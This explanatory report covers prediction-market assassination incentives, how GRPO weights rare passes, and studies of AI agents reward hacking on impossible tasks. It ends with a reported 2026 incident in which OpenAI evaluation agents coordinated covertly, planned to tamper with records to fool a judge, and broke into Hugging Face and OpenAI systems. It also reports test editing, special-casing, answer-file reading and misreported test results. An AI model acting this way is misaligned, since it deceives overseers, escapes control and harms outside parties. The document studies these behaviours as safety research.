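The best-known objection to prediction markets is that a contract on a public figure's death would reward the killer. In 2003 the press attacked the Policy Analysis Market, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, as "terrorism futures". Di and colleagues report that Congress shut it down over concerns that terrorists would have more reason to attack if they could trade on the result.

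In a small market, with b at $1,000 and a base probability of 0.1%, the logarithmic market maker would pay a killer at most about $6,900, which is very little for a crime with such severe penalties. But the reward grows in proportion to b, so a deep enough market could still tempt someone.

Other people can also raise the reward by betting against the outcome they want. When a reader asked how to encourage Lsusr to write more, another suggested doing this. Someone who wants a post can bet that there won't be one, and Lsusr can then win the money by taking the other side and publishing. People who want a politician dead could likewise keep betting that he will survive. Their bets would hold down the price of contracts on his death, so a killer could buy far more of them cheaply than the market maker alone would sell. The logarithmic limit would not stop this, and the bets would look to an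 observer like confidence that the politician was safe.

A principal-aligned rule would remove the killer's profit, but it would have to cover everyone who might commit the murder. A company can afford to cover a few employees working on a project. An open exchange would have to pay every trader a bonus for each day the politician stayed alive, so it is much cheaper not to list the contract.

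## How AI training weights a rare success

A prediction market pays more per dollar bet on an unlikely event because its contracts were cheap. In AI training, a model often scores 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing it, however hard the test is. A widely used training method then rescales these scores so that a pass counts for more when the model rarely passes. Some researchers think this helps models learn hard problems, while others worry that it reinforces lucky guesses and shortcuts.

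### Learning from passes and failures

A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next word or word fragment at random, according to probabilities it has learned, so it can answer the same question differently each time. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt many tasks, scores each complete attempt, called a rollout, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An automatic checker often assigns the score, for example by comparing an answer with the known solution or running a program against tests.

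*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model makes a group of G rollouts at one task, often 8 or 16. Each rollout's weight is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores (a measure of their spread). Training then makes rollouts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely, with a stronger effect the further a weight is from zero.

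Suppose that k of the G rollouts pass. The average score is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. A pass scores 1, so its weight is:

(1 − k/G) ÷ (√(k(G − k))/G) = √((G − k)/k)

The same steps give a failure a weight of −√(k/(G − k)). In a group of 16, a pass has a weight of √15, or about 3.87, if it is the only one, and a weight of 1 if it is one of eight.

These weights work like a fair bet whose stake changes with the pass rate. A fair bet on an event that happens one time in 16 makes a profit of $15 per dollar staked when it wins. With one pass in 16, the pass gets a weight of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26, so the weight on the pass is 15 times as large. The stake shrinks as passes get rarer, so the weight on a pass grows only as 1/√p, where p is the pass rate. With a fixed stake, it would grow as 1/p.

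The size of the group also caps the weight. A group needs at least one pass to produce any weights, so no pass in a group of size G can get more than √(G − 1). The only success in a group of 16 gets 3.87, whether its chance was 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

### A large weight in a small update

The 3.87 applies to one rollout, but the change to the model depends on the whole group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that the group's update equals √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average change that would make the passing rollouts more likely and the same average for the failing ones.

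| Passes out of 16 | Weight on each pass | Weight on each failure | Size of the group's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0 | none | 0 |

When one of 16 rollouts passes, its weight of 3.87 contributes 0.24 to the average over the group. When eight pass, each with a weight of 1, together they contribute 0.50. A lone pass therefore counts almost four times as much as each of the eight, although its group changes the model only about half as much. All of the positive contribution in that group comes from one rollout, so if it passed by a fluke, no other passes dilute its effect.

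Training also seldom samples a rare success. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* that when the pass rate is small, the chance that a group of G attempts contains any pass is roughly G times that rate. If a success has a 1 in 1,000 chance, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 would contain one.

Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 tasks, using groups of eight and difficulties taken from a large collection of maths problems. Tasks with a pass rate below 10% or above 90% accounted for 17.0% of the total update under GRPO, compared with 14.3% without the division by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation shifts training towards extreme tasks, but by much less than one might expect from the figure of 3.87.

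### Why researchers might want this

Mroueh (2025) derived the same weights in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and treated the emphasis on rare passes as useful. Mroueh writes that when a model seldom succeeds, "we want to reinforce those successes".

Some evidence suggests that models learn more from hard tasks. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, used GRPO to train models on a tenth of the available examples. Training on the examples that the model failed most often gave gains of up to 47%, compared with 3 to 15% for easy ones. They attribute the difference to hard examples continuing to produce a mix of passes and failures. A model soon passes every attempt at an easy task, and GRPO makes no update when all 16 attempts in a group pass.

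Others think the weight on rare passes is too small. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) argues that GRPO underestimates the advantage of correct answers to hard questions, because it learns only from groups that contain a pass. A success with a 1 in 1,000 chance would get a weight of about 31.6 if GRPO used the true pass rate, but it gets at most 3.87 in a group of 16. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes a method that increases the weight on such successes.

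He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, studied mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They found that GRPO almost never made the least likely correct proofs in a group more likely. This is consistent with the formula, which gives every pass in a group the same weight, however unusual the proof. They then reduced the reward for more predictable proofs by up to a quarter and strengthened the penalty for drifting from the original model. With these changes, the model solved 8,023 of 9,600 problems during training, compared with 7,860 under ordinary GRPO.

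The proof checker Lean accepts only valid proofs, so an unusual proof that passes is always worth learning from. With a weaker checker, an unusual pass could just as easily be a new way to cheat, and a bonus for rarity would reinforce the cheating too.

### Lucky guesses get the same weight

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that the weight on a pass doesn't depend on how the model reached the answer. Suppose a model works out the answer to a four-option question 10% of the time and otherwise guesses. It passes 32.5% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25), and 31% of those passes come from reasoning. If one rollout in a group of 16 passes, its weight is 3.87 whether the model worked out the answer or guessed it.

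Lone passes are uncommon on four-option questions, because a model that guesses every time gets about four out of 16 right. They are much more common when the answer is a small whole number. A random whole-number guess from −10 to 10 has a 1 in 21 chance of being right, and 16 such guesses contain exactly one pass about 37% of the time. In a standard set of maths training problems, 24% have answers in that range, and Wang and colleagues classify 56% as having answers that a model could guess with measurable success. Answering "2" to every question in the set would score 2.7%.

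They tested a method called SignBalance, which gives every pass a weight of 1 regardless of how many other rollouts passed. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), it averaged 36.6% over eight maths tests, compared with 34.2% for GRPO. With 3 billion parameters, the gain over GRPO was only one percentage point, from 42.8% to 43.8%. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching for information. It averaged 37.8% over six tests, while the best rival system scored 36.4%.

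The gains are modest and are weak evidence that the weighting was the problem. The small model did three points worse than GRPO on MATH-500, a test where guessing rarely works. Its largest gain was six points on SAT maths questions, but all scores on that test are multiples of 1/64, so the gain may amount to four questions. Wang and colleagues also chose the best version from each run by its average score on the same tests they reported, which tends to inflate scores.

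The results of the other methods in the comparison are harder to explain. Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation, so a lone pass gets 1.9 times the weight of a pass that is one of eight, down from 3.87 times. If that extra weight was doing much harm, Dr. GRPO should have scored higher than GRPO, but on the small model both scored 34.2%. DAPO, which keeps the division, scored 36.3%, almost as much as SignBalance. These methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't rule out harm from lucky guesses.

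*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) provides more direct examples. In one, a model answered "40" to a geometry problem without showing any working and received full reward. When the researchers trained models on one problem at a time, problems that the original model had failed in all eight attempts sometimes improved performance and sometimes damaged it badly. Training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full set. The hard examples used by Pikus and colleagues still produced a mixture of passes and failures, which may explain why their results seem to conflict with these.

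A model that guesses the right answer isn't deliberately cheating, because it hasn't tampered with anything. But GRPO would give the same advantage, 3.87, to a lone rollout that passed by editing the tests. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that shortcuts are concentrated in medium and hard tasks.

### What survives selection

Even without GRPO, a developer can favour shortcuts by keeping only the attempts that pass. Suppose an honest solution succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and a shortcut succeeds once in 100. Out of 100,000 attempts, about 100 pass honestly and 1,000 pass through the shortcut, so 91% of the passes are shortcuts. This is the earlier Bayes calculation, applied to one model's attempts instead of a crowd of participants.

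Making more attempts doesn't change that share. The chance of at least one pass is about 67% with 100 attempts and nearly 100% with 1,000. Either way, a developer who keeps the first pass has a 91% chance of keeping a shortcut.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this argument about programs that pass their tests but are wrong. Trying again until a program passes cannot make a pass more trustworthy, so more computing cannot raise the method's accuracy above a certain limit. They also found that weaker models tend to produce more of these false passes, which *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed on three sets of programming problems. The same limit applies when developers keep whatever passes as training examples.

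Reinforcement learning can also preserve this mixture. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from a known result about an idealised form of training that rewards passes but penalises departures from the original model. Such training makes passes more common without changing the proportions among them. In the example, if training raised the overall pass rate from 1.1% to 90%, shortcuts would still be 91% of passes, but they would rise from 1% to about 82% of all attempts.

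Real training doesn't follow the ideal exactly. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each. Before training, these wrong answers made up about 13% of passes. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, their share fell to 2.5%, because failures on the other problems made the model less likely to give them. When the same wrong answer worked on every problem, its share averaged 16%, but results varied too much between runs to show a clear rise. With larger training steps, its share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. This suggests that a trick that works on many tasks is more dangerous than a lucky answer to one question, though a real language model might behave differently.

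A checker that makes random mistakes is less of a problem. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that random errors slow training but don't change the final accuracy, as long as the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. But a shortcut isn't a random error, because a model that finds one can use it again.

### Changing the weights or the tasks

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, criticises dividing by the standard deviation because this gives some questions more influence than others. The table compares Dr. GRPO's weights with those of GRPO and SignBalance for groups of 16.

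| Method | Weight on a lone pass | Weight on each of eight passes | Update from a group with one pass, relative to a group with eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3.87 | 1 | 48% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.94 | 0.5 | 23% |
| SignBalance | 1 | 1 | 12.5% |

Both alternatives reduce the influence of a lone correct solution as much as that of a lone lucky guess. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the pass rate on the hardest quarter of tasks reached 99% under GRPO and 88% under Dr. GRPO. Part of that gap may exist because GRPO learns faster: it divides by the standard deviation, which is never more than 0.5, and this makes every update larger. The simulation had no shortcuts, so it measured only the drawbacks of switching to Dr. GRPO.

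Developers can also filter the tasks. *DAPO* (2025) discards groups in which every rollout passed or every rollout failed, and samples new tasks to replace them. This avoids wasted effort, but it keeps groups whose only pass is a shortcut. In the earlier example, about 16% of groups of 16 would contain a pass and be kept. Most of those passes would be shortcuts, and each one that was the only pass in its group would still get a weight of 3.87.

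*LEGO-RL* (2026) applied a stricter filter before training, keeping only programming tasks that a model solved one, two or three times in four trials. This filter would keep a task with a 1.1% pass rate about 4% of the time, so it would remove nearly all tasks like the one in the example. But if a task had a shortcut that worked half the time, the filter would keep it 88% of the time.

Filtering by pass rate also throws away tasks that a model could learn from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) warns that DAPO's filter narrows training to problems of medium difficulty, and proposes making more attempts at hard ones instead. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), a small model failed all 64 attempts at about 7% of a set of competition maths problems. A model can solve some problems like these with guidance based on their solutions. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports that one model given such guidance solved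 78 of 98 previously unsolved problems at least once.

Other unsolved tasks are broken. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked a collection of programming tasks in which hidden tests decide the reward. Of the tasks their model never solved, 74% had a test that rejected correct solutions, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. Dropping the never-solved tasks did not clearly help, but repairing or removing the flawed tasks raised scores by 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points on two benchmarks.

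Wrong solutions that passed the tests were a separate problem. A pass-rate filter would not have removed them, because they made up 19% to 36% of passing solutions at every level of difficulty. Many were probably honest mistakes. Adding tests that caught a quarter of them did not detectably change the trained model's scores.

Some developers remove tasks once they see a model exploiting them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes cutting a pool of several million tasks to nearly one million of the hardest and best, then removing more when new reward hacks appeared during training. This works only for hacks that someone recognises. Moya, Thornley and Lin proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) that it is impossible to tell from the rollouts and the checker's verdicts alone whether any of the passes are wrong. Finding out requires another source of information about which answers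 are correct, such as a person who knows the subject.

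## Experiments on AI agents given tasks they cannot solve

Researchers give AI agents impossible tasks, which no legitimate solution can pass. Every pass is therefore reward hacking, so the researchers don't have to judge whether it is genuine. The agents are language models that work through many steps on their own, for example by editing files and running tests.

In the basic condition, (q − p)R > c + dF, p is now the chance that honest work passes and q is the chance that a shortcut passes. Agents in these experiments usually receive nothing for passing, so the reward, R, stands for how strongly their earlier training makes them try to pass.

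Passing a task is a fixed prize because it counts the same however hard the task is. We would therefore expect agents to cheat more on hard tasks than on easy ones, but only slightly more on impossible tasks than on hard ones. We would also expect them to cheat more when the reward is larger and less when the shortcut takes more effort. The evidence on difficulty and effort mostly fits these predictions, but the evidence on rewards does not.

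### How often agents cheat

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made impossible versions of 103 programming problems and 349 repairs to real software. Each task came with a written specification and a set of tests. In the "one-off" version, they changed the expected answer in one test so that, for example, a function that should return 4 had to return 5 to pass. In the "conflicting" version, they added a contradictory copy of a test, so the function had to return both 4 and 5. The instructions told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

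GPT-5, the most capable model tested, passed 76% of the one-off software repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off programming problems. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that gave the wrong answer only in the case that the faulty test checked.

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave the programming problems to Anthropic's newer models in November 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). All the passes were on one-off tasks, of which Sonnet passed 43%.

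In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) used criminological theories to predict when agents would cheat. They wrote 20 small tasks, such as checking whether a phrase is a palindrome. For each task, four tests agreed with the specification and one contradicted it. Each model made 120 attempts.

| Model | Attempts in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% |
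| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% |

Sonnet 5.5 never cheated here, although it cheated on 43% of Ghosh's one-off tasks. Ghosh's problems were harder and came with different instructions, and either difference could explain the gap. A cheating rate measured on one set of tasks may therefore not carry over to another. *CheatBench* (2026), which tests agents on ten kinds of work, similarly notes that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the shortcuts the researchers planted.

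Training also affects how often a model cheats. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small OpenAI model on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. Its hack rate on the impossible programming problems rose from 3% to 38%, although its chance of honest success was zero both before and after the training.

### Harder tasks, more cheating

Impossible tasks cannot show whether cheating depends on the chance of honest success, because that chance is always zero. To test this, researchers need tasks of varying difficulty that an agent can solve honestly, each with a shortcut available.

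In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. Each game had five difficulty levels. Wordle, for example, allowed six guesses at the easiest level and two at the hardest. At every level, agents could also read the answer in a hidden file or exploit a flaw in the game's code, and software recorded when they did.

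Five models played each game ten times at each level. For most combinations of model and game, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. With only ten plays, a measured rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points, but chance is unlikely to produce the same trend in so many combinations. The rules did not clearly forbid opening other files, so some agents may just have been exploring, but curiosity alone would not explain why they did it more in harder games.

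Coding agents behaved similarly. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) planted the solutions and tests inside 89 realistic computing tasks. Five newer models tended to open these files more often on tasks that took longer to solve honestly, though longer tasks also give an agent more time to come across them. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which compares eight models on 20 tasks, reports that more of the models tended to cheat on tasks at the limit of their ability.

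Difficulty seems to have a similar effect during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), every unmonitored training run on hard problems produced a model that reward hacked, compared with 60% of runs on easier ones.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) made honest work easier by giving agents more data. Seven agents had to build models that predict one column of a table from the others. In two of the three tasks, they could find part of the pattern honestly, or score higher by looking up answers in training rows closely related to the test rows, a method that would be useless on new data. Across all three tasks, agents cheated in 70.7% of runs with 100 rows, 52.7% with 10,000 rows and 47.9% with 100,000.

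In one of the lookup tasks, though, cheating did not fall as the data grew. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the shortcut was still the easiest way to get a high score on that task.

The third task fits the prediction less well. Its answers were coin flips, so honest work could not reliably beat 50%, yet agents cheated in only 16.3% of runs, compared with 82.5% and 72.5% in the two lookup tasks. This is possibly because matching similar rows looks like ordinary data analysis, while fitting predictions to the results of coin flips is more obviously wrong. The definition of cheating also lowered the figure. Agents often looked at the test answers, but the AI models judging the runs were told not to count this if the submitted solution didn't depend on them.

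### The effort a shortcut takes

Zhong and colleagues found that the easier a software repair was in its original form, the more often agents cheated on its impossible version. This looks like the opposite pattern, but every impossible version has the same zero chance of honest success. The original difficulty can therefore only affect other terms in the condition, such as the effort that cheating takes. They point out that an agent may have to understand a complicated program before it can cheat.

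Roth, Samanta and colleagues varied this effort directly by hiding the answer to Wordle in six increasingly difficult ways. In the easiest, the instructions told the agent where to find the answer, and in the hardest, the agent had to search through many folders and decrypt a file. The hack rate fell as the answer became harder to reach. Two of the five models cheated every time they were told the location and never otherwise. The hack rate partly measures skill at searching, since an agent that never finds the answer cannot use it.

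Three models also played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. The models often played several games before they first cheated, but after that they almost always cheated again. This fits the condition, because once an agent has found the answer file, using it again takes hardly any effort.

### Raising the stakes

If agents weigh costs against benefits, a larger reward should make them cheat more. Roth, Samanta and colleagues told one group of agents only to win. They told a second group that they would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing, and they told a third group that another model would replace them if they lost. The stakes made little difference overall, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less when the stakes were higher.

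Ozer and Nti found a similar pattern among the three models that cheated in their main experiment. Threatening the agents with shutdown barely changed the cheating rate, which was 67% with the threat and 68% without it. Telling them that they had failed repeatedly raised it to 86%. But Ozer and Nti had planned to test the two kinds of pressure together, and the combined effect was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing several hypotheses. They separated the two only after seeing the results, so the difference needs confirmation.

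A sentence threatening punishment may not change the reward an agent pursues. No one shut down these models for failing, and their training may already have made them try as hard as they could to pass. Ozer and Nti suggest that models may also recognise a dramatic threat as a sign of a test. These results are therefore stronger evidence against using threats in experiments than against the idea that rewards matter.

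### Stronger models and stated principles

A more capable model is better at both honest work and finding shortcuts, so we can't tell from the condition whether it should cheat more. In 2025 Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, although Anthropic's newer models cheated less than an older one. Ghosh's results were also mixed, since Sonnet 5.5 cheated far more than either the larger Opus or the smaller Haiku.

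The comparison with Haiku is the most informative because the two models did about equally well on the honest versions of the tasks, where Haiku passed 57 of 60 and Sonnet passed 29 of 30. Yet on the same 60 one-off tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times and Haiku twice. The odds of honest success cannot explain that difference, and training probably does.

Asking a model about cheating reveals little about whether it will cheat. Ozer and Nti first gave each model 200 written dilemmas, each with an honest option and a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut, but then cheated in 86% of the coding attempts.

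### Cheating on sight

Agents may cheat because they have tried honestly and failed several times. Zhong and colleagues found some support for this. Letting agents submit several times, and telling them which tests had failed, raised the average cheating rate on conflicting software repairs from 33% to 38%.

But 16 of the 55 cheats that Ghosh recorded were already in the agent's first version of the code, before it had run any tests, let alone failed one. Agents that cheated had not failed more times in a row than agents that didn't. Ghosh chose this analysis after seeing the main results, but it draws on several hundred runs.

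Cheating at once is compatible with the basic condition, because an agent that can read the tests may notice the contradiction immediately and doesn't need to fail first to learn that honest work will not pass. The finding is better evidence against the idea that agents must get frustrated before they cheat than against the condition.

### A state that builds up before cheating

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for something like frustration inside three models. They had each model write short stories about 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, with the work going well in some and badly in others. None of the stories involved cheating. They then subtracted the model's average internal activity for the "well" stories from its average for the "badly" stories. They call the resulting pattern "task badness". It grew stronger as they told a model about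 more failed attempts, up to about ten.

They then measured the pattern while Qwen3.6-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, worked on impossible software repairs. In runs where Qwen cheated, the pattern grew from about 3.8% to 6.1% of total activity over the ten turns before Qwen first changed a test. In runs where Qwen didn't cheat, the pattern grew by only 0.2 percentage points. After Qwen cheated, the pattern fell almost to the level seen on solvable tasks.

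Changing the pattern also changed how often Qwen cheated. On a task where it normally cheated 97% of the time, subtracting a moderate amount of the pattern cut the rate to 39%. On another task, adding the pattern raised the rate from 41% to 87%. With the moderate subtraction, Qwen still identified the tests as impossible but kept making honest attempts for longer. Neither the odds nor Qwen's assessment of them had changed, so the odds cannot explain why it cheated less.

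Subtracting twice as much stopped the cheating completely, but only because Qwen misreported test results. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed just after receiving a message that it had failed.

This study is fairly good evidence that such a state affects cheating in Qwen, but the state does not determine whether Qwen cheats. In 73% of the runs without cheating, the pattern at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. The artificial changes were about ten times as large as the natural rise, so the natural state probably accounts for only part of the cheating. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma-4-31B. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was strong in failing runs whether or not the model cheated.

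The gradual build-up in Qwen and Ghosh's finding that agents often cheat immediately could each hold for a different kind of task. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used repairs to large programs, which can take dozens of steps, while Ghosh used single functions whose tests an agent can read in a moment. The two studies also used different models.

### What one sentence can change

Ghosh tested whether adding a sentence to the instructions would stop Sonnet 5.5 from cheating on the same 60 one-off tasks.

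| Sentence added | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will check the whole session for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work and test results | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case the tests | 1 |

Sonnet's honest work did not measurably suffer. It passed 28 or 29 of 30 solvable tasks under every version of the instructions.

In the basic condition, a notice of review should work by raising d, the chance of getting caught, but two results suggest that fear of detection is not the main reason the notices work. The most effective sentence did not mention a reviewer. Ghosh also gave Sonnet a second tool and falsely described it as unrecorded. An agent that only wanted to avoid detection should have used that tool to cheat, but Sonnet cheated on four of the 60 tasks and used the other tools each time. Four cheats are too few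 to settle the question.

Other models responded differently to a notice that a person would review every change. In Ozer and Nti's tasks, the notice cut Kimi K3's cheating rate from 95% to 43% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 97% to 75%. The rates for DeepSeek and Qwen hardly changed, and Gemini cheated every time with or without the notice.

Ozer and Nti also gave the agents a clearer rule, which said that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. With this rule, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts, and they reported the conflict in 279. The five models that had cheated before had done so in 88% of comparable attempts.

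This makes the earlier rates look less alarming. The original instructions told agents to follow the specification, but also told them that the task would be accepted only when all the tests passed. Some of the cheating may therefore have happened because agents read unclear instructions differently. Confusion can't explain all of it, because in their reasoning the agents recognised the conflict in 97% of the cheating attempts and described the solution as a hack, hardcoding or cheating in about a third.

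Zhong and colleagues had found an equally large effect in 2025. GPT-5 passed 92% of the conflicting programming problems when told to pass all the tests, and 1% when told to stop and explain any flawed test. On software repairs, however, strict instructions only reduced its pass rate from 66% to 54%. Giving it an explicit way to abandon the task and ask for human help cut the rate to 9%.

Instructions were less useful in the data-analysis tasks. Prasad and colleagues added a rule that warned against the kinds of shortcut they had planted, but cheating fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. One likely reason is that the agents were still told to get the highest possible score, and an honest solution scored lower. Ozer and Nti's sentence resolved that kind of conflict by specifying which instruction took priority.

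A rule also works better when the person writing it knows what to forbid. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni gave agents increasingly specific warnings about the planted solutions and tests. The table shows how often each model opened the solution and test files.

| Model | No warning | A shortcut may exist; avoid it | Information may have leaked; don't exploit it | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
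|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The vaguest warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini opened the files more often after that warning, perhaps because the warning revealed that there was something to find. The difference was 12 points on fewer than 90 tasks, so it could be chance.

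The vague warning is also the most realistic, since developers can't name a shortcut they don't know about. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation tried to improve their scores by breaking into another company's systems.

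## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test that even the best models usually fail and that includes some impossible tasks. Within hours they had a way to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. OpenAI's scoring would have accepted those answers, but the agents wrongly expected a stricter check and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get past it.

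### How ExploitGym scores a pass

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which uses 898 security flaws in real software, including a browser's JavaScript engine and the core of the Linux operating system. An agent receives a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to turn the flaw into a working attack on a test copy of the program. If the attack works, the agent can read a secret string, called a flag, which it submits as proof.

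To pass a task in the published test, an agent must capture the flag, but an AI judge also reads the record of the attempt and rejects it if the agent relied on a different flaw or some other shortcut. With two hours per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but passed only 120 tasks (13%). Without the judge, its score would have been 75% higher. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did best, with 226 flags and 157 passes (17%).

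Some of the flaws probably can't be turned into an attack, because they only let an intruder crash the program. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports that the ExploitGym researchers said 60 to 70% of the tasks are solvable, which leaves roughly 270 to 360 that are not. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), for 198 of the tasks, none of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer.

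If both figures are right, OpenAI's models had at some point produced correct flags for at least 70 tasks that nobody can solve in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test had no judge, so it would have counted those flags as passes.

### From a request for help to an attack

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, and it gave some enough computing power to run for days. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message on a shared internal service asking for ideas. Other agents found it and replied.

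*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that more than 50 agents were using the message board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

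On the first night, the group worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so any agent could have submitted its flag and passed. But some agents had read the ExploitGym paper, and they warned the others that a judge would check how each flag had been obtained. They also believed that having seen a flag would count against an agent later, and they called agents that had seen one "poisoned". Hundreds of agents spent the next few days looking for ways to make a false pass look genuine, including tampering with their own records.

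In one line of work, the agents searched for information about the scorer, which led them to target Hugging Face for records of earlier attempts at the test. On 11 July they gained access to the company's internal systems. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 then active on the board. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

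Agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, when a security alert led staff to investigate. Hugging Face had already announced that someone had attacked it, and on 20 July OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

### Bad odds or more time?

OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 that its models had never solved. Those tasks make up 22% of the test, so each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others.

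The basic condition predicts this for tasks that agents cannot pass honestly. But agents with impossible tasks also had more time to find the board, because they kept running while agents that solved their tasks could submit and stop. OpenAI's technical report also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. The 93% may therefore reflect extra time as well as poor odds of passing honestly, and neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators separated the two effects.

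### What OpenAI and the investigators blame

OpenAI identifies four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from each other. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

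OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to training. It reviewed the records and found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computing environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Some of those attempts were rewarded. One agent, which had to recreate a program without seeing the original, obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward. Agents that were supposed to work alone also shared data more often as training went on. OpenAI thinks they carried the habit over from other tasks, on which it had trained them to work together.

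OpenAI had also accidentally included impossible tasks in training. In May, it gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files the agent couldn't reach, and the agent tried to break through the restrictions. A few days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note asking other agents to upload it. So the behaviour seen in July began before the ExploitGym runs, on tasks unrelated to hacking.

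OpenAI also blames missing safeguards. It had switched off some protections to measure the models' full hacking ability, and was not monitoring the agents' reasoning during these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that monitoring with the benefit of hindsight, and an alert is only useful if someone acts on it. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an earlier message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

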